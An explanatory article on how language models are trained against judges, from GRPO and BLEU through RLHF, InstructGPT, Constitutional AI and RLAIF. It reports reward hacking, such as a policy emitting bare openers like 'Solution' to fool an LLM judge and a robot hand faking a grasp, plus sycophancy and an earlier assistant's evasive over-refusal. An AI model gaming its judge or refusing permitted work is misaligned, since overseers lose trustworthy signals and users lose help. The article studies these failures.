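# Grading language models with language models: the circular need for a capable judge

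## Why does training a language model need a judge, and why is the need circular?

A large language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces writing. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of existing text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on a later model.

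Pretraining needs no judge, because the text itself contains the right answer at every position. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly. On the web, a plausible continuation of a question may be another question or a wrong answer from a forum, so developers add a later stage, post-training, to teach the model to answer well. This stage commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human examples limit how good a model can become, and that they often leave out the checking and reconsidering that help with hard problems. Reinforcement learning can raise this limit because nobody has to write a good answer in advance; something only has to recognise one when the model produces it.

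That something is the judge. It may be a person, a program or another model.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it writes several outputs, which differ because the program picks tokens partly at random. The judge gives each output a numerical score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring outputs more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with another prompt. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way directly after pretraining, using 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question over 10,400 steps. The model's single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The judge was a set of simple rules that mainly compared final answers with known ones and ran code against test cases.

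*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm behind this run, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an output did than the other outputs for the same prompt. For a group of rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the judge scores four answers 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4, so the answers differ from it by −2, 0, 0 and +2. The squares of those differences average 2, so the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. (This follows *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which divides the sum of squares by the group size. Dividing by one less gives about ±1.22 instead of ±1.41, which doesn't change which answers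 are favored.) Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The algorithm then makes the token choices in the 6-point answer more likely and those in the 2-point answer less likely, while the advantages of the two 4-point answers have no effect. It keeps the changes small by limiting how much a single update gains from shifting a token's probability and by penalizing the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

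Now let the judge confuse the best answer with the worst.

| Answer | Sound judge's score | Advantage | Confused judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 2 | −1.41 | 6 | +1.41 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D (best) | 6 | +1.41 | 2 | −1.41 |

The arithmetic is the same as before, and the policy learns to write more answers like A. Nothing later in the loop catches the mistake. Daily Dose of DS's 2026 tutorial *The Reward Signal Problem for Agents* points out that GRPO takes one number per response, regardless of where the number came from.

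The loop depends on the differences between the judge's scores. A uniformly generous judge does no harm, because scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8 give the same advantages as 2, 4, 4 and 6. A judge that gives all four answers a 4 is useless, because every advantage is then zero. *RePO* (2025) describes this loss of signal as a particular problem on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard for the policy. A judge whose scores differ only by noise is worse. Dividing by the spread turns scores of 3.9, 4, 4 and 4.1 into advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, the same as for 2, 4, 4 and 6, so noise changes the policy as much as real differences in quality would.

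So the judge has to tell apart several attempts by one policy at one prompt, and these are often much alike. It also has to keep up with the policy as it trains. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model (a model trained to score outputs) may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. It therefore keeps training the reward model on the policy's new outputs, mixing in 10% of older data.

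*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes a control in which small Qwen2.5 models were trained using GRPO with random rewards, which did not distinguish good responses from bad ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over four tests of instruction-following barely changed, from 34.3 to 35.3, whereas training with a reward model raised it to 45.9. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 30.1 to 25.8 with random rewards. The paper mentions that random rewards have improved the mathematics of another group of models, Qwen2.5-Math, apparently by drawing out ways of reasoning that the base models already had. Random rewards failed to produce this improvement in two other model families.

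### Why counting words was not enough

Researchers in translation and summarisation had automatic judges long before they had capable language models. The best known is BLEU, which scores a translation by its closeness to one or more translations by professionals. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain the calculation. It counts how many of the candidate's word sequences of length one, two, three and four also occur in a reference, and caps the credit for repeats, so that a candidate consisting of "the" ten times, set against a reference that contains "the" twice, gets two out of ten. The four resulting fractions, $p_1$ to $p_4$, go into a geometric mean, and a brevity penalty BP marks down candidates shorter than the reference:

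$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right)$$

This crude count worked well for translation, the task it was designed for. Twenty people rated 250 sentences translated from Chinese on a five-point scale, and BLEU's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of the judges who knew only English and 0.96 with those of the bilingual judges. *ROUGE* (2004) applied the idea to summaries, counting the units that a machine's summary shares with ideal summaries written by people.

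Two good translations of the same text will share many words because both have to convey what the source conveys, but two good replies in a conversation may share none. If a friend suggests a film, "Sure, what's on?" and "I'm too tired tonight" are both fine replies, yet a metric based on word overlap would score one at zero if the other were the reference. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) compared overlap metrics with human judgement and found only a small positive correlation on casual Twitter conversations and none on a set of technical support dialogues. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) offers the same explanation, that a dialogue has no gold standard to compare with. When these metrics are used for training, an answer that improves on the reference also loses points wherever it departs from it, so the model is again limited to imitating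 the reference.

The verdict against BLEU was a little too harsh. Chang and colleagues took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and had modern language models write the references. With five references per prompt, BLEU picked the answer that users preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with about 77% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. BLEU also worked as a training reward. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a score of 44.6 when trained with BLEU, just short of the 45.9 it reached with the reward model. But BLEU's accuracy depended on which model wrote the references. A single reference from a leading model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement with users, while one from a tiny Qwen model gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing the longer answer. Counting matching words can therefore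 work as a way to judge answers, provided that a capable model has already written a good answer to compare them with.

### The circle

The difficulty can now be set out as an argument with three premises.

1. Reinforcement learning reliably improves a policy only if a judge can tell the policy's better outputs from its worse ones.
2. For open-ended work, such as essays, advice or research plans, only a capable reader can tell them apart.
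3. The reader has to be automatic, because the loop produces more text than people can read, and a capable automatic reader is itself the product of such training.

At 512 outputs a step, the R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million outputs, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. If all three premises hold, training the first model that is good at open-ended work requires a model that is already good at it.

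The commenter faul_sname argued informally in a LessWrong discussion, *planning in llms insights from alphago*, that a model needs enough training to distinguish good outputs from bad ones before a loop of this kind can start, so there will be no "ChatGPT-Zero". The name refers to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go from scratch by playing against itself. This was possible because the rules of Go determine who has won, however badly both sides play, whereas no such rules determine which of two condolence letters is better.

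There are four ways to avoid the circularity, and each contradicts a different part of the argument. First, people can judge at least a sample of the outputs, so the reader doesn't have to be automatic (contrary to premise 3). Second, where the work is less open-ended than it looked, a program can check the output against an answer key or a set of tests, so no capable reader is needed (contrary to premise 2). Third, judging may be easier than producing, in which case the reader in premise 2 can be less capable than the writer it trains. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calls this principle widely recognised, and *RLSR* (2025) uses it to let a model reward its own outputs. Fourth, pretraining alone may yield some ability to judge, in which case a usable reader doesn't have to come out of reinforcement learning (contrary to premise 3). *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) takes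 this view, citing evidence that base models can partly estimate whether their own answers are correct.

Nobody who takes one of these routes disputes premise 1, and the problem it raises tends to return. In the same LessWrong discussion, faul_sname expected a model to improve by training on its own judgements for as long as recognising a good output stayed easier than generating one. Another commenter replied that training removes this advantage: once the model generates only what it recognises as better, it judges all its outputs equally good, which leaves no training signal. The same commenter suggested testing any such scheme by asking where the improvement comes from. In Go, it comes from the game itself, which the program can explore without limit. A model that learns only from another model's opinions gains no new facts about the world, and may just find strange text that the other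 model rates highly.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning works where an exact answer checker exists, but that developers fall back on fragile learned rewards for open-ended answers, partial credit and most of alignment. As of November 2026, the gap between these approaches remained.

### Rewarding a model and measuring one

Developers use judges to supply the reward during training and to measure a finished model, for a leaderboard or a decision about release. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls the first use training-time evaluation, where the judge's feedback enters the objective that the model learns from. The same judge can do both, but different errors matter in each. A judge that is generous on some prompts and strict on others can still work for GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt, but it can make a measurement that adds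 up scores across prompts misleading.

Most other errors do far more harm in training than in measurement. When a judge only measures a model, its weaknesses haven't shaped the model's answers, and a wrong verdict changes one entry in an average. BLEU's correlations of 0.96 and above come from this setting. The metric pools its counts over a whole test set, and the BLEU paper describes allowing "some freedom at the sentence level" as deliberate. A reward has to be right about each output, because the training algorithm reinforces outputs individually.

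A judge's mistake can matter much more in training than in testing. In a test of a thousand answers, wrongly marking one as correct adds a tenth of a percentage point to the model's score. In GRPO training, if all 16 of the policy's answers to a hard question are wrong and the judge mistakenly gives one of them a 1 and the rest a 0, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so that wrong answer gets an advantage of +3.87. A correct answer gets only +1 on a question where the policy gets 8 of 16 right. The rarer a false reward is among the answers to a question, the larger its advantage. Training then makes whatever fooled the judge more common in the next round, when the judge will reward it again.

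*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a training run in which a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had the apparently easy job of comparing the policy's output with a reference solution. The policy ended up writing little more than openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no reasoning after them, and the judge kept marking them correct until the training collapsed. Testing the judge on ordinary models' answers might never have revealed the flaw, because those models seldom stop after one word when given a problem to solve.

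DeepSeek tried to avoid this danger, the start of what researchers call over-optimisation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in the second round of reinforcement learning for R1, the company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that training against them for longer could teach the policy to exploit the reward model.

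## How did human comparisons supply the first usable judge?

The first usable judge for tasks with no automatic score came from human comparisons. People picked the better of two outputs, and their choices trained a second model, the reward model, to take over the judging. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that this worked for simulated robots and video games, and the method reached a general-purpose language model five years later. It is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

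### Backflips from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, considered robot tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where people can recognise a good result but can't easily write a formula for it. Paying someone to score everything the robot does would cost far too much, because this kind of reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers instead asked people about a small sample of the behaviour and trained a neural network to predict their answers.

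Three processes ran side by side. The policy acted in the game or simulator and learned from the reward the network predicted. The software picked pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the policy's behaviour, and a contractor chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The network trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

With 700 comparisons per task, the policy came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. The policy matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to understand. The contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so a whole run used between half an hour and five hours of human time.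 Their comparisons covered less than 1% of the policy's experience. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips, a behaviour that had no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

### Why people compared outputs

Nobody could have shown that robot how to do a backflip, because its body is nothing like a person's, but people could still recognise a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which includes text from 2026, gives the same reason for using comparisons to train language models. It adds that neither answer has to be good, because the model still learns something when a labeller picks the less wrong of two wrong answers.

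People don't score outputs consistently, although scores should be more useful than comparisons because they also show how far apart two outputs are. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the first of OpenAI's papers to apply the method to language models, describes an early version that asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labellers would often use the scale differently. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The ratings also drifted during training, because labellers adjusted their standards to whatever the changing policy was producing. A 7 from the first day therefore meant something different from a 7 from the last, which made the ratings a poor measure of improvement. Asking labellers only to choose between outputs shown side by side avoids this drift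 because they don't use a scale.

### From choices to scores

The training loop needs a number for each output, and a comparison only gives a winner. Christiano and colleagues bridged the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

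$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose an untrained or half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A with a probability of about 0.69. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

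$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeller chooses B, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. In both cases training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, so it is more than twice as large when the labeller chooses B (0.69 instead of 0.31).

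Training on these comparisons produces graded scores, even though each label records only which response a labeller preferred. If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 0.73 probability that A is preferred, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.99. If 95 prefer A, the loss is lowest at a difference of about 2.9.

The scale measures how reliably people prefer one answer, which can differ from how much better that answer is. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's weaknesses. Actions of type A are always worth 1 to the person judging. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the person notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise judges them to be worth nothing. The average value the person assigns to B is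 still 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model will score A higher.

### The judge had to be able to read

In the robot and Atari experiments, the network could learn to judge from scratch because the features it had to detect were fairly simple, such as whether the robot was upright or the car was overtaking, but a few thousand comparisons are too few for a network to learn English.

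Paul Christiano meant to move on to language almost immediately. He recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he and Alec Radford built a prototype in mid-2017 using LSTMs, the neural networks that dominated language processing before the transformer, but it "didn't look promising enough to scale up". He doesn't say why, so the prototype is weak evidence about what went wrong. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving took up the idea in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019, while colleagues at OpenAI were developing GPT-2, a transformer pretrained on web pages.

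In that project, Ziegler and colleagues started the reward model from GPT-2 itself because, they wrote, it "needs to understand language". They added one new layer to the pretrained network, which had 774 million parameters, to turn its internal representation of a text into a single number. The network had already learned what sentences mean during pretraining, so it only had to learn from the labels which ones people liked.

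For simple preferences this took very few labels. The researchers asked labellers to choose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations of a passage from a novel, and in a separate task the most vividly descriptive. Showing four at once let labellers compare more outputs for each passage they read, and the loss extends naturally from two options to four. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained policy's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 labels made no clear difference. Ziegler and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that pretrained language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples.

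Human labels therefore broke the circle only after pretraining had produced something that could read.

Once trained, such a judge can score far more outputs than people have labeled. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used at most 60,000 labels to train a policy that produced two million outputs. At half a minute each, a person would need about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work, to judge them all.

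The policy became what the paper calls a "smart copier". On news articles, 98% of the sentences in its summaries came straight from the source, though it did learn to skip irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these copied summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, and 96% of the time on Reddit posts. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They also suspected that some labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. The judge had learned the labellers' preferences correctly, but those preferences were a slightly flawed guide to good summaries.

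The same team also accidentally trained a model against a judge that ranked the worst answers best. One night, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. It also flipped the sign of the penalty that keeps the model's text natural, so the text stayed fluent while training pushed the model toward whatever labellers liked least. The team had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and by the time the researchers woke up, the model wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

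Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, went back to the Reddit summaries and put most of their effort into the labels. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking how often the labellers agreed with the researchers. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team collected 64,832 comparisons.

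This time labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries, which cover more. Correcting for length lowered the trained models' scores by about five percentage points.

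The paper also examined the judge on its own. Its larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, chose the original summary over a version with the participants' roles swapped 97.2% of the time. Such a swap would barely change the score from a metric that counts matching words. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. It did worse when the edits made the summary shorter (62.6%, against 76.4% for people), so it had learned a bias towards length. Doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8. This fits the idea that reading ability limited the judge more than the number of labels did, although a larger network may also learn more from the same labels.

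### InstructGPT

OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters that customers could use over the internet. To get useful work from it, people had to write the start of a document whose natural continuation was what they wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the summarisation method to everything customers asked for and named the resulting models InstructGPT.

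The researchers hired about 40 contractors after testing candidates on how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. The training then had three steps.

1. The contractors wrote answers, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four outputs yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the reward model had many more comparisons to learn from than there were prompts.
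3. The policy practised on about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all, and the reward model scored its answers. The training algorithm was PPO, from which GRPO was later derived.

Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the paper, explained in an interview, Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, why the demonstrations came first. If a model is terrible at summaries, ranking its summaries doesn't help much, so it is better to show it some good ones first and use comparisons later for finer adjustments. The prompts also posed a small circular problem. Customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, because it didn't follow them, so the contractors had to write the instructions for the first version.

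Labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should only use information from the prompt, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

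These verdicts might have been too favourable, because they came from the same labellers whose preferences had shaped the models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had produced no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

Ouyang and colleagues also reported how accurate the judge was. Two labellers agreed on which output was better 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of labellers they had never seen with 69.6%. So the automatic judge could predict a person's choice about as well as another person could. The researchers used the same 6-billion-parameter judge to train policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion parameters. They had found larger reward models unstable to train.

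The InstructGPT paper contains a good argument for using a learned judge. Only about 18% of what customers wanted was classification or question answering, which researchers could already score with automatic metrics. About 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on FLAN, a large public collection of language tasks, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to that model's 78% of the time.

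People disagree about how much of the improvement came from the judge and how much from the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues found that imitating demonstrations gave a clear improvement over a well-prompted GPT-3, and that training against the reward model gave another clear one. Yet Christiano, who had managed the team, wrote in 2023 that imitation "works nearly as well". He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect on the world if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. A commenter on the same post replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. That overstates the role of RLHF, since the models in between had improved in other ways too, but Christiano's claim about ChatGPT is also a guess.

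### Why the labels go out of date

A reward model learns from the outputs that labellers compared. Training then changes the policy, and its new outputs may look quite unlike the old ones, so the reward model has to extrapolate to kinds of text for which it has no labels.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. The early clips had taught the judge only part of what the game rewards. Ziegler and colleagues compared a summarising policy trained with fresh labels throughout against one trained only on labels of the original model's outputs. Labellers preferred the version with fresh labels roughly two times in three. Fresh labels made no difference when the task was to continue a text in a happy or descriptive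 style.

Judging also gets harder as the policy improves, because the remaining differences between outputs are subtler. ROUGE, the word-overlap metric for summaries, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on outputs from Stiennon and colleagues' imitation-trained models. On outputs from the model trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

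One remedy is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy, as in GRPO. All three of OpenAI's language papers subtract it from the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to output $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it. If training has made an answer 20 times more likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty takes about 0.3 points off the answer's score. The judge has to score the answer at least that much higher for the policy to gain from moving towards it. The penalty keeps most outputs within the range the labels cover, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. When the penalty was weak enough, Stiennon and colleagues saw over-optimisation, with summaries getting worse as their scores rose.

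The other remedy is to collect more labels. Ziegler and colleagues did this during training and found it very hard to manage. A bug in any part stopped the whole process, and by the time they had identified a bad labeller, the reward model had sometimes already trained on that person's answers. They recommended working in batches instead, by collecting labels, training the reward model, training the policy, and then collecting labels on the new policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues worked this way. InstructGPT's training used some comparisons of outputs from later policies, though most were of outputs from models trained only by imitation.

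Collecting labels in batches became the norm. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 rounds of data collection, according to Lambert, who still counts the need for labels on the current model's outputs as one of the two main difficulties with preference data. Casper and colleagues point out that collecting new labels too often wastes much of the information in the old ones, while waiting too long lets the policy start producing outputs that the reward model scores unreliably.

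### Where human labels fall short

The other difficulty on Lambert's list is cost. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. But their labellers were glancing at two-second clips. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelling for the Reddit summaries, which people had to read and think about. Lambert now puts the cost of doing the job well at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A contract of about $500,000 counts as small. It might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. Buyers usually discard much of the early data.

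Many new teams therefore skip human labels and use somebody else's reward model or labels written by models. Companies with popular products can also get labels from their users, by asking which of two answers is better or putting a thumbs-up button under each reply. This is cheap, but Casper and colleagues warn that it can bring in biased or deliberately poisoned data.

People also disagree about which answer is better. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of between 63% and 77% from three of the best-known projects. How far a rate like InstructGPT's 73% limits the judge depends on where the disagreements come from. If they all come from toss-ups, no judge could predict more than about 73% of the labels, and the reward model had already reached the limit. If labellers instead make mistakes equally often on every pair, then each picks the better answer about 84% of the time (0.84²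 + 0.16² is about 0.73), and a perfect judge would match 84% of the labels. Ouyang and colleagues couldn't easily tell these two cases apart, because only one contractor labelled most of the comparisons, "for cost reasons".

Labellers sometimes disagree because they want different things, not because one of them made a mistake, and a single score per answer favours the majority's preference. InstructGPT's labellers were a small and particular group. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Labelling forms have since become more detailed, and labellers now often rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers still commonly reduce these ratings to a plain choice before training, which discards most of the extra detail.

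People also approve of things that merely look right, which is a more awkward problem for a judge built on their approval. The copied summaries were an early case. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked just like grasping on the labellers' flat screens. With text, a confident tone can mislead labellers in a similar way. InstructGPT instead hedged a lot, and the researchers suspect this was because they had told labellers to reward humility. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many factors to say.

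Better instructions and closer contact with labellers solve some of these problems, as Stiennon and colleagues found with copying. Lambert reports that developers can now detect and reduce a preference for long answers or heavy formatting fairly easily. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, is harder to reduce because labellers like it too and nobody thinks to forbid it in the instructions. One open question is whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers to it, since the flattery works on that person.

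Finally, some work is too hard for labellers to judge reliably. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked model-written summaries, with as much time as they wanted, and missed more than half of the critical errors. They cite another in which people overlooked security holes in code that a model had helped to write. More money or more labellers wouldn't obviously fix this, because people who all miss the same error will still agree with each other. In the Arize interview, Long Ouyang said he expected the problem to grow. His example was a model that reviews changes to a program. A contractor might need a very long time to tell whether the review was any good, or might not be able to tell at all.

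Developers have responded partly by changing what they ask people to do. According to Lambert, much of the human effort outside preference labelling now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of models' abilities. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can build comparisons automatically by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. For other tasks, Ouyang suggested building models that help people evaluate other models.

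## When could models take over the labelling from people?

Models took over part of the labelling in late 2022, once they could follow a written instruction about which of two answers to prefer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first used them to replace its human harmlessness labels, which had worked worst. Crowdworkers had rewarded an earlier assistant for dodging questions. It often refused to discuss anything controversial, and after one objectionable question it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Giving the crowdworkers new instructions would have meant collecting the labels again, and RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) instead had a model label the answers according to a short list of written principles, the "constitution", which the researchers could change by editing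 a sentence.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

The researchers began with an assistant that had been trained with RLHF to be helpful but had not been trained to refuse anything. In the first stage, it corrected its own replies.

1. The assistant gets a prompt meant to draw out a harmful reply, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app for the job.
2. An instruction asks it to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. It answers that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
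3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new reply advises against the hacking.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions. Each round uses a principle picked at random from a list of 16.
5. The researchers fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with the assistant's answers to ordinary requests.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten replies were still generally less harmful. With the largest models, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked about as well.

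The second stage is RLHF with a model in place of the human labeller. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each baiting prompt. A separate feedback model then receives the conversation, one principle (for example, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?") and the two answers, marked A and B. The software takes the probabilities the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token, without asking for an explanation, and scales them to add up to 1.

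Suppose the feedback model gives response A a probability of 0.7 and response B a probability of 0.3. The label then records a 70% preference for A, much as if 70 out of 100 people had chosen it. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. Letting the feedback model reason in writing before it chose made its choices more accurate but pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers had to limit them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

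The reward model learned from 182,831 of these machine-labelled comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning against it produced an assistant that was almost never evasive and that crowdworkers found more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison was slightly biased against the human labels. In the final test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, but the people who provided the older labels had never had that instruction.

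People still wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and 42,496 of the baiting prompts, and they provided all the helpfulness labels. The assistant that wrote the critiques and revisions had also been trained on human feedback. But in the basic version of the second stage, the feedback model had only been pretrained. It had not learned from any preference labels, yet the labels it produced were good enough to train on.

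### Human labels against machine labels

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, so it couldn't show how good the machine's labels were by themselves. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared machine and human labels on the same pairs of outputs. People had already labelled the pairs, and PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, labelled them too. Models tend to favour an answer for its position, so the researchers showed PaLM 2 L each pair in both orders and averaged the two results. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the machine labels, then trained a policy against each. The reward models and policies all started from the smallest PaLM 2 model. People then judged the policies' outputs.

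| Labels used in training | Summaries: preferred to the starting model | Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model | Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Machine | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| None (the starting model) | – | – | 64% |

The small differences on summaries and helpful dialogue were not statistically significant. When people compared the two trained policies, they preferred the one trained on machine labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues estimated that machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

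On summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same winner as the human labeller 78% of the time, and an earlier estimate put agreement between people at 73–77%. This comparison favours the model, because the summary data included only pairs on which the human labeller was confident. On the two dialogue tasks, which had no such filter, the model's agreement with people reached only about 69% and 72%, even with the best prompts. Policies trained using the model's labels still performed as well as or better than those trained on human labels. Mistakes partly cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of labels, as long as they aren't all biased in the same direction.

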